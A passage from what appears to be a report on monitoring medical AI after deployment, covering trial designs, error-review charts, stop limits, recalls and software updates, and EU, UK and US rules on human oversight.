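A children's hospital in Nashville used this design in the CLOT trial, which Walker, French and colleagues (2023) report in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*. A model calculated every patient's risk of a blood clot on admission and daily afterwards. The hospital's record system randomly assigned each admission to one of two groups. In one, a blood specialist reviewed patients with a risk of 2.5% or more and, where suitable, advised their doctors to give a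 drug that prevents clots. In the other, nobody acted on the score.

Walker and colleagues measured accuracy only in the group without the advice, because the advice might have changed outcomes in the other group. Anyone reviewing accuracy alone would have rated the model a success, because it had an AUC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%. But it did not reduce clots, which occurred in 77 of 8,717 admissions with the advice (0.9%) and 58 of 8,710 without it (0.7%), a difference that could be due to chance.

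The advice also had little chance to work in this trial. The specialists did not review patients at weekends or on holidays, so they saw only 490 of the 974 high-risk patients. They recommended the drug for 287, and the doctors started it for 74 of them (25.8%).

Without the random groups, the drug would have appeared from the records to cause clots. Among high-risk patients, 9.5% of those whose doctors followed the advice had a clot, compared with 4.2% of those whose doctors did not. The 9.5% represents only seven clots, and after the researchers adjusted for predicted risk, the difference from the comparison group could be due to chance.

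The ethics committee waived individual consent because the risk was minimal and asking every family was impractical. Such a waiver would be harder to defend for a system that withholds treatment. These trials need not be expensive. In *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, a London hospital handled screening, consent, randomisation and outcomes through its health records, without a dedicated research team.

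### Comparing sites and testing cleared patients

When patients within one hospital are randomly assigned to groups with and without alerts, the same doctors treat both groups. A doctor who has seen many alerts may start to recognise similar patients without one, which makes the alerts look less useful than they are. Randomising whole wards or hospitals avoids much of this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best test of whether using a model is safe, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that it can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

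In a **stepped rollout**, every site gets the system, but in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If six hospitals start two months apart, the last waits ten months longer than the first. This is fairer than excluding some hospitals permanently, and many organisations would have to introduce the system gradually anyway. The analysis must allow for changes over time, such as a winter surge in infections, and six hospitals may be too few to detect a small benefit. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital is cheaper, but any other change in care during the same months can distort the result.

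The direct remedy for verification bias is to give a random sample of cleared patients the test they would otherwise miss. A Dutch-style telephone service could, for example, call some low-risk patients in for a heart tracing. The trial protocol *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* goes further than sampling. In one group, the researchers cancel a blood culture, a test for bacteria, if the model predicts a less than 5% chance of a positive result. In the other group, the laboratory analyses every culture, which should reveal how many infections the model would have missed.

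This works less well for rare diseases and risky tests. In the X-ray example, the software cleared roughly 9,900 patients, 20 of whom had cancer. CT scans of 500 of them would find about one cancer and expose the rest to radiation for no medical benefit. Taking biopsies from women with clear mammograms would be unethical. In such cases, expert rereading and a cancer registry are better choices, even though both miss some cancers.

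### Adjusting for treatment

If a hospital cannot randomise, it can try to correct the figures statistically. One method uses only untreated patients and gives more weight to those whom doctors would usually have treated. If doctors treat 90 of 100 similar high-risk patients, each of the ten untreated patients counts as ten. The method fails if doctors treat all 100, because there are no untreated patients to count. This becomes more likely as the AI becomes more accurate and doctors follow it more closely. The ten may also differ from the other 90 in ways the records do not show, such as having looked well to the doctor at the bedside.

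Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied a simpler approach, which uses a control chart to compare outcomes with predicted risks in untreated patients only. They showed that this is valid if doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if any bias from unrecorded facts stays constant over time. A hospital cannot fully check either condition from its own records.

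Simulations by Feng and colleagues show that trust in the AI can delay the discovery of a fault. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it, the chart took much longer to detect a fault that mainly affected high-risk patients, because those patients had left the monitored group. Trust made little difference when the fault affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally. When doctors also began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the fault began, the chart's power fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider that timing unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model starts to fail.

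Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues later simulated the monitoring of a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, where doctors could arrange an early follow-up appointment. Monitoring that ignored the effect of these appointments was the fastest method when the fault affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other scenarios. Randomising the appointments sped up detection of only some faults. The most consistent method checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients, and it worked about as well without randomisation. A hospital may therefore be able to detect a fault without a random comparison group, though it would still need one to measure the benefit to patients reliably.

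Counting what doctors do after an alert is cheaper and raises few ethical problems. Suppose the share of flagged patients who deteriorate has fallen from 50% to 25%. If doctors treated nearly all of them promptly, prevention is a plausible explanation. If doctors treated only 10% and treatment halves the risk, the share would have fallen only to 47.5%, so something else must have changed. Faster or more frequent treatment does not necessarily benefit patients, because a sepsis alert can also lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who do not need them.

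### When there is no comparison

Even if a small hospital treats every flagged patient, has no other sites and is unwilling to hide alerts, its review can still set lower and upper limits on how many alerts were right. In the first example, 25 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated despite treatment, and nobody knows how many of the other 75 would have deteriorated without it. If the treatment did not cause any of the deterioration, the alert was right about at least 25 patients and at most 100. If trials have shown that the treatment halves the risk in similar patients, 50 is a reasonable estimate. For cleared patients, the review should report the known misses as the minimum number of misses.

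When doctors have withheld treatment, experts can estimate what might have happened with it. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried this with doctors' predictions, not an AI's. They studied 1,431 patients in Pittsburgh who never woke after a cardiac arrest and died, most of them after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor recovery. Small groups drawn from 38 experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued treatment.

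All the experts put the chance below 1% in 36.2% of cases and at 1% or more in 15.9%. They disagreed in the rest. The experts knew that the patients had died. Those from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders, so a hospital should use outside reviewers. The work took 1,032 hours of expert time.

A hospital could use this method to identify the deaths that almost certainly did not result from the decision to withhold care. It should list the others as "outcome without the decision unknown" and not count them as correct predictions. Leaving them out would also distort the results, because doctors had expected the remaining patients to do better.

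## Acting on what a review finds

Finding a fault within days doesn't protect patients if the hospital then takes months to decide what to do. A hospital should agree on its response before it switches the system on, because people who have come to depend on a system can usually find a reason to delay.

### A plan with two limits

Suppose a network of hospitals uses software that reports 400 chest X-rays a day as normal. Each morning, radiologists reread 28 of the previous day's X-rays, chosen at random. They normally disagree with the software on 5%, mostly over trivial findings, and enter the results on a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart designed to detect a rise to 8%. The review plan sets two limits on the chart's score.

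| | Investigate | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Score reaches 3 | Score reaches 5, or the software misses a finding that needs treatment the same day |
| Who acts | The radiologist in charge of the software | The same radiologist or a deputy, one of whom is always on call |
| What they do | Look for the cause and report within two working days | Switch the software off within an hour |
| Who reads the X-rays | The software | Radiologists, most urgent first |
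| False alarms from the score | About one every 100 days | About one in more than two years |

An investigation takes a few hours of staff time, so the network can tolerate several false alarms a year. Stopping the software requires stronger evidence because doing so delays reports for hundreds of patients. The radiologist must be able to stop it without calling a meeting, but restarting it should require more than one person's agreement.

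The power to stop using the software is of little use without a fallback. If the network has cut radiologist posts because the software does their work, nobody will be free to read 400 extra X-rays a day. The network could keep a contract with an outside reporting service, or ask the developer to keep the previous version available. Switching the software off for one planned day a year would show whether the fallback works.

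### Four days in March

On Monday 2 March, the network installs version 4.2, which has a fault in how it reads images from one make of X-ray machine. Half the images the software clears come from that make, and the error rate on them rises from 5% to 25%. The overall error rate rises to 15%, which means 40 extra errors a day.

| Date | Errors in 28 rereads | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
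| Monday 2 March | 1 | 1.0 | The network installs version 4.2 after the morning's rereads |
| Tuesday 3 March | 4 | 2.1 | Nothing |
| Wednesday 4 March | 4 | 3.2 | The radiologist in charge starts an investigation |
| Thursday 5 March | 5 | 4.8 | She finds that 11 of the 13 errors since Tuesday involve one make of machine |
| Friday 6 March | 4 | 5.9 | She switches the software off before the day's X-rays begin |

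The fault affects four days of X-rays and causes about 160 extra errors. With a monthly panel and a week to act, it could have lasted 37 days and caused about 1,480 extra errors.

On Thursday, she could also have switched the software off for that make of machine alone. This would have prevented about 40 errors and given radiologists only 200 extra X-rays a day. The plan should therefore require her to stop the software at a score of 5 and allow her to stop it sooner.

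### Finding the cause

A problem found in a review could come from the data feed, the patients, the software version or the way people use the system. Investigators can check the feed by comparing the images the software received with the originals. They can check whether the patients have changed by comparing their ages and reasons for referral with those of earlier months. To check the version, they can run the old and new software on the same images. To check how the system is used, they need to watch staff at work, since a clinic may have begun sending children's X-rays to software tested only on adults.

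In the invented case, the network runs 300 stored images from the affected machines through both versions. By Monday 9 March it has found 15 errors from version 4.1 and 75 from version 4.2. It goes back to version 4.1 on 11 March, and for two weeks radiologists review every cleared X-ray soon afterwards. The developer delivers a repaired version on 30 March. The network tests it silently on new images and puts it into use on 20 April. If the repair had failed, the network could have stayed on version 4.1 or retired the software.

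Investigators should examine how people used a device, a question they may be tempted to skip. Price cites an analysis of incident reports to the FDA in which problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to harm patients as technical problems. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* gives examples from the analysis. One patient's blood sugar fell too low after receiving insulin without the carbohydrates that the dosing software had recommended. Some people having heart attacks delayed seeking care because their home heart monitors showed a normal rhythm, although the monitors could not detect heart attacks. Better software would not have prevented the insulin error, and the monitors needed a clearer warning more than a repair.

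The analysis covered 266 reports about machine learning devices from 2015 to 2021. Ten of the 18 use problems harmed someone, compared with 33 of the 248 technical problems. The reported use problems were therefore about four times as likely to cause harm, though technical problems did more harm in total. The difference in rates may be partly due to reporting, since people may report their own mistakes mainly when somebody gets hurt. Most of the technical problems concerned the data going into the device, which is a good reason to check that data first.

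Incident reports can also put a problem in the wrong category. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 incident reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many of those were user errors, such as using expired test strips. The number of reports about a device is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

### Searching back through past patients

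Switching the software off on 6 March does not help the patients it cleared earlier that week. According to the network's logs, version 4.2 cleared 1,600 X-rays, 800 of them from the affected machines. About 200 of those 800 reports are probably wrong. The daily rereads have already covered about 56 of the 800, which leaves about 744 that have not been reread.

Radiologists first reread the X-rays of patients who went home from the emergency department and those whose referral mentions a symptom such as weight loss or coughing up blood. They then reread the X-rays that the software classed as normal with the lowest confidence, followed by the rest. At 250 a day, the work takes three days. If one error in ten matters to the patient's care, about 20 people need a phone call and an appointment, and the others need only a corrected report. The radiologists also reread a sample from the machines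 that seem unaffected, in case the fault extends to them.

The search is harder when nobody knows when the fault began. The last day the CUSUM score was zero is a reasonable first estimate, but the search should start somewhat earlier to be safe. The order in which staff contact patients also depends on what the software does. If it renews prescriptions, staff should first call patients who are still taking a high-risk drug, because a call can prevent the next dose.

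None of this is possible unless the system records, for every output:

- the patient, the date and the time;
- the input, or a link to a stored copy, and the machine it came from;
- the output, any confidence score and the cut-off in force;
- the version of the software, of any model it relies on, and of the settings and data connections;
- who received the output and whether anyone changed it.

The connections matter because a change of image format alone disabled the SickKids kidney model. The hospital should keep these records for at least as long as the slowest harm takes to appear, even if it retires the software. If it deleted them after 30 days, as happened to the raw data in the FAMOS study, it could not trace a cancer discovered a year later.

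### Recalls

Sometimes the hospital learns of a fault from the manufacturer. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

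First recalls were most common soon after clearance, even in estimates that account for many devices being too new to have had a late recall. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and another 1.7% in the two years after that. Hospitals should therefore review newly cleared products most closely, although few are recalled in their first year.

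When the study ended, 59% of the recalls were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A hospital's fallback may therefore have to last much longer than the five days in the invented case. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that fixed a fault but that the manufacturer didn't call a recall, so they probably undercounted the faults.

Public incident reports often give no warning of a recall. For 22 of 43 recalled devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries, though searching by manufacturer and device name may have missed some. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

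### Agreeing on updates in advance

A good review of version 4.1 provides little evidence about version 4.2, but the hospital does not have to repeat all the work. It can run both versions on the same 2,000 stored images and have radiologists read only those on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 60 images, reading those 60 is enough to determine which version makes fewer errors on the whole set, because on the other 1,940 both versions are right or both are wrong. The comparison cannot show how many errors the two versions share.

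In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A **predetermined change control plan** lets it obtain permission for a set of future changes when it first applies to market the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

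- **Description of modifications:** a limited list of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. All must stay within the device's intended use.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance and test data kept away from the developers.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

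The manufacturer can then release a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol. If a change fails its test and the plan itself is at fault, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the change. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If each version were compared only with the previous one, and could pass while being 1 percentage point less sensitive, five updates could lower sensitivity by 5 points without any of them failing.

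These plans do not replace local tests. Version 4.2 might have passed the checks in such a plan if few of the developer's test images came from the affected make of machine. A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals, so two hospitals with the same product may be running different models and should check before they pool their results. The FDA wants the labelling to warn users that updates may alter performance, and many new versions need a new device identifier. A hospital can use that identifier to search for past patients only if it stores the identifier with each output.

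### When another company changes the model

Many newer products rely on a **foundation model**, a general-purpose AI model that other companies adapt to their own uses. Suppose a product that renews prescriptions is built on one, and the model's owner updates the model but the product's version number stays the same. The hospital's log will show no change, so investigators who compare product versions will find nothing, and nobody will know from what date to search for affected patients.

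Manufacturers, too, may have little insight into how a foundation model was trained or when it changes, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper from August 2026. Change control plans work poorly here because a manufacturer cannot easily specify another company's changes in advance. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that under US quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but the performance of generative AI can drift without any distinct change.

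The FDA says the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, regardless of who made the model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency has not decided how to handle updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports options ranging from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before marketing in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would be reasonable only if someone had the power and the duty to stop the device when monitoring found a fault. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical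 Devices*, and comments on it closed on 19 October.

Under one proposal, the model's owner would voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file with information such as known failures and "update notification commitments" (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). This would help the FDA's reviewers, but a manufacturer also needs to be able to delay an update until it has tested the new version. A contract that fixes the model version and guarantees several months' notice of any change would be more useful, although it would only delay a change, because model owners eventually retire old versions.

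The manufacturer should also run the same test cases every week, in case something changes without notice. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the failure rate is more informative than any single answer. If about 10 of 500 cases normally fail and 30 fail one week, something has probably changed. The manufacturer should then tell every hospital the date of the last normal run, so that each hospital knows where to start searching its logs.

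## What EU and UK law require before and after use

European device law requires manufacturers to look for faults in medical software and to warn the hospitals that use it. The EU's AI Act will add a duty of human oversight. A hospital that lets software clear chest X-rays without a radiologist will need to know whether a silent trial before use and monthly rereads afterwards meet that duty.

Two EU laws will apply together to medical devices that use AI. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 covers the safety of devices, including software, and sorts them into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. The AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI, and these will apply to medical devices from August 2028. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI device automatically counts as high-risk unless its manufacturer is allowed to certify it itself, as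 with some Class I devices. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the oversight rule as it stood after the amendments of July 2026. It has five paragraphs:

1. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively "during the period in which they are in use".
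2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements.
3. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The developer builds them into the system, specifies them for the hospital to carry out, or does both.
4. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its outputs. They must also be able to stop the system safely and to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation".
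5. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt.

Testing before use cannot satisfy this article, because it ends before the period of use begins. It can only help the developer and the hospital choose suitable measures under the third paragraph.

Periodic review has a stronger claim than validation before use to count as human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Article requires oversight during the period of use, which lasts for months or years, so a panel that meets monthly falls within it. A control chart is one way to watch for anomalies, as Article 14(4) requires. The word "reverse" in that paragraph also leaves room for correction after an output has taken effect, as when a panel finds a missed tumour and recalls the patient.

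The fifth paragraph also supports this reading, because it shows that the legislators knew how to require confirmation before every action and did so for only one kind of system. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes people overseeing how a system functions and addressing its effects over its whole lifecycle. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes some of the same words.

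The argument against counting testing and periodic review as human oversight starts from Article 14(2) of the EU AI Act, which treats oversight as a defence against the risks that remain after other requirements are applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, record-keeping and accuracy. Article 72 separately covers monitoring after release. If testing and periodic review already amounted to human oversight, Article 14 would add very little to these requirements.

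The words "in any particular situation" are also difficult to satisfy through periodic review. A radiologist who rereads 10% of cleared X-rays cannot override the AI's decision on the other 90%, and recalling a patient later does not reverse a delay in treatment.

Later review can be part of Article 14 oversight but is unlikely to be enough alone. Article 14(4) requires that people be able to intervene in a particular case, but not that they check every case. A hospital could meet this requirement by letting radiographers send any doubtful image to a radiologist, keeping someone on call who can switch the software off, and rereading a sample of images often enough to correct errors while correction still helps. For software that doses insulin, a monthly review should not count as a way to reverse errors, because they can cause harm within hours. No court has settled whether later review is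 enough, because the article does not yet apply to medical devices.

The reference to autonomy in the third paragraph is ambiguous. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, argue that oversight should fit the autonomy a system is designed to have, so that nobody has to read every output of a system meant to work partly alone. A stricter reading is that more autonomy calls for more oversight. Both readings can be right, because more oversight could mean larger samples and faster alarms.

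Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. If such a decision is allowed because the person consented, they can demand human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 is more likely to apply when software discharges someone from a cancer clinic than when it sends a normal X-ray report to a family doctor who then decides what to do.

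### Checks before sale

Other provisions clearly require testing and later review, however Article 14 is interpreted. Under the MDR, a manufacturer must carry out a **clinical evaluation**, gathering and assessing clinical data to show that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. For most devices above Class I, a **notified body** (an independent organisation authorised by a government) then checks the evidence and issues a certificate. This process is called **conformity assessment**.

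Once the AI Act's requirements apply, the same assessment will cover both the Act and EU medical device law. The EU's device experts and its AI Board explained this in joint guidance in June 2025 (MDCG 2025-6). Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, says the 2026 amendments don't change this, but warns that its members may need a new authorisation under the AI Act.

The assessment covers the product, not its performance in each hospital. A notified body could easily have missed the change of file format that disabled the SickKids kidney model. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, include site-specific technical validation among the requirements they identify for healthcare facilities. But Article 26, which contains most of a hospital's duties, does not mention a local accuracy test. Its closest requirement is that input data under the hospital's control be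 relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital could probably comply without running a silent trial, but it would be unwise to skip one.

### Checks during use

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital that uses high-risk AI must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system on the basis of the developer's instructions;
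- suspend the system, and tell the developer and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months.

The second duty gives the developer a lot of influence over the quality of monitoring. If the instructions are to "review performance regularly", a hospital that rereads ten X-rays a year can claim to have followed them. Before buying a system, hospitals should therefore ask how many cases the instructions require them to reread and what error rate should make them stop using it. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

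Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer itself to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan. A developer that already has such a plan under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) can add the AI Act's elements to it.

The MDR also requires manufacturers to summarise their monitoring results. For devices in Class IIa and above, the summary is a **periodic safety update report**, which sets out the device's benefits and risks, the number of people using it and any corrective action.

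| Device class | Report | How often the manufacturer updates it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Post-market surveillance report | When necessary |
| IIa | Periodic safety update report | When necessary, and at least every two years |
| IIb and III | Periodic safety update report | At least every year |

These intervals are far too long for the report to give timely warning of a problem. If nobody noticed the faulty update in the earlier example, which added 6 errors a day, until the next annual report, it could cause about 2,190 extra errors, and twice as many over two years. The manufacturer must monitor continuously between reports, but the MDR does not specify how many cases anyone must reread or how large a rise in errors the monitoring must detect.

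### A prostate scan under both laws

Shojaei and colleagues analysed a hypothetical AI system that sorts MRI scans for prostate cancer. The system reads each scan and the patient's clinical information. If it rules out significant cancer with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis. It sends all other scans to a radiologist, including those it rates as probably normal. The team of lawyers, radiologists and AI specialists classified the device as Class III, compared the duties that would apply under the two laws, and grouped them into ten categories.

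Both the MDR and the AI Act cover monitoring plans and the investigation of serious incidents. The MDR requires more of the manufacturer on recalls and safety notices, and only the MDR requires reports of a rising trend in minor incidents, such as a growing number of obvious cancers that the system labels with low confidence. The AI Act has stricter requirements for logs and data quality, and only it explicitly requires human oversight.

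Suppose a review meeting finds several cancers among the scans the system cleared. Under Shojaei and colleagues' analysis, the events would run like this:

1. The hospital treats the cluster as a suspected serious incident, tells the manufacturer and the authorities, and preserves the scans and the AI's outputs.
2. The manufacturer reports to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly. A serious threat to public health shortens the limit to two days.
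3. The manufacturer investigates with the hospital's help. If the fault affects one scanner setting, it sends a safety notice to every hospital that uses the device.
4. The hospitals send scans made with that setting to radiologists until a corrected version arrives.

The deadlines in the second step begin only once someone suspects that the device caused harm, so they don't shorten the detection delay. Shojaei and colleagues also advise hospitals to avoid local fixes during the investigation, because these could destroy evidence. This advice should not discourage a hospital from switching the system off, which Article 26 may require.

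For the cleared scans, they suggest that radiologists reread a fixed proportion, chosen at random. At a single hospital, this sample may be too small to reveal much. They cite an estimate that such a system could cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%. If that means it clears 125 of the 1,000 scans a hospital performs in a year, a 20% sample contains 25 scans. Even if none of the 25 contained a missed cancer, the true miss rate could still be as high as 11%. A manufacturer that collected the same sample from 40 hospitals would have 1,000 scans, and finding no missed cancers among them would lower that upper limit to 0.3%. Monitoring by manufacturers under Article 72 could therefore measure the miss rate better than monitoring by hospitals under Article 26, provided that hospitals send in their results and the manufacturer also looks for faults at individual sites.

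The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for prostate cancer, because a missed case may not be discovered for years. The hospital should instead follow the requirement to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time.

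| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Commission rules on where device law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in medical devices, a year later than first planned |

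Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed rules. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 by name, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a medical device high-risk does not apply until August 2028.

Many devices will remain exempt after the August 2028 deadline. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software that clears mammograms or X-rays today could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline, and perhaps to delay major improvements afterwards. The Act sets a separate final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

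The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law protects patients at least as well. It can limit Article 14, but not Articles 26 or 72. The Commission would struggle to justify removing Article 14, since Shojaei and colleagues found no specific human oversight requirement in the MDR.

A change to the AI Act could help with testing before use. It will let developers of medical AI test a system in real-world conditions before marketing it, under a procedure that the original Act reserved for other high-risk uses. They must still follow the medical device rules on clinical studies.

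### The proposed revision of device law

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations that would move them from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, according to the text quoted by CPME (2026), the European doctors' organisation. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, so Articles 14, 26 and 72 would no longer bind the makers and users of medical AI. The Commission would instead update the safety requirements in the device regulations to take account of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

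Hospitals' duties could disappear in the process. The safety requirements in device law govern how manufacturers design their products, so it is hard to see where a hospital's duty to assign trained overseers or suspend a risky system would fit. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B. It required the Commission to carry the rules on human oversight and post-market monitoring over into machinery law, but did not mention Article 26.

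Manufacturers want a single set of rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe was disappointed that the Omnibus exempted industrial AI but left medical devices under both the AI Act and device law. CPME would rather keep the current frameworks and develop better guidance. The complaint about duplicate paperwork is fair, but a reform could remove the duplication and still keep the hospital's duties by copying them into device law. The Commission's proposal would also make periodic safety update reports less frequent. This matters less because even a yearly report is too slow to catch a fault.

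The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states' governments adopted their position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that this position would weaken independent testing and lower the safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, which earn money from this testing, but its concern about AI is reasonable. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text.

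### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and no general legal duty of human oversight for medical AI. Some NHS hospitals already use DERM to discharge patients without a dermatologist seeing the image. UK data protection law gives people safeguards against significant decisions made by software alone, much as EU law does.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Stronger post-market surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. A manufacturer must have a surveillance plan, actively collect data on its devices in use and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and threats to public health. It must also write periodic reports, at intervals broadly in line with the EU's.

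These duties fall on manufacturers. For hospitals in England, the closest legal counterpart is an NHS safety standard called DCB0160, which requires an organisation to assess and manage the clinical risks of health software before it goes live and while it is in use. The standard requires a list of hazards and a written safety case, but it does not require the hospital to measure the software's accuracy, including its miss rate, on its own patients.

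The MHRA is using its AI Airlock programme to work out what better rules might require. Since 2024, selected manufacturers have used it to test difficult regulatory questions with the agency and the NHS, though taking part does not mean a product is approved. One of the first projects was the FAMOS monitoring service. Its loss of raw data shows regulators that monitoring requirements achieve little unless someone is also required to keep the data. A second phase, announced in late 2025, included seven more technologies, among them software that writes clinical notes.

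In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, to advise it on a new framework. The Commission took public evidence until February 2026, and its recommendations are due the same year. It can only advise, so the government and the MHRA would have to turn any recommendation on testing or monitoring into rules. Great Britain still accepts many devices with a European CE mark, so weaker EU checks could affect patients in British hospitals too.

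## What US federal and state law count as oversight

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Article 14. The FDA regulates the companies that make medical devices, while the states license doctors and hospitals and regulate many insurers. A monthly reread of X-rays can therefore meet one authority's requirements but not another's.

### When a clinician's review removes the need for FDA permission

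A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must:

- avoid analysing medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments;
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline;
- support a health professional or give them recommendations;
- let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

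The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can check the reasons for a recommendation. A program that advises a lower dose of a blood thinner and shows the doctor the kidney test and guideline behind the advice could qualify, but not if it changed the dose itself.

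The exemption favours real-time supervision. A developer who leaves the decision to a clinician may be able to sell the software without FDA review, but testing and later checks, however extensive, do not qualify software for the exemption. The exemption depends on what clinicians can review, but they may not review it. In the patient-message simulation, physicians could have corrected every faulty draft but sent many unedited. An exempt tool may therefore reach patients without FDA review or reliable review by a clinician, so a hospital has good reason to run its own silent trial.

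Software that clears chest X-rays cannot use the exemption, because it analyses images. Nor can a chatbot that advises patients directly.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as systems that interview patients or write reports. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, but MedTech Dive reports that most AI devices do not use generative AI.

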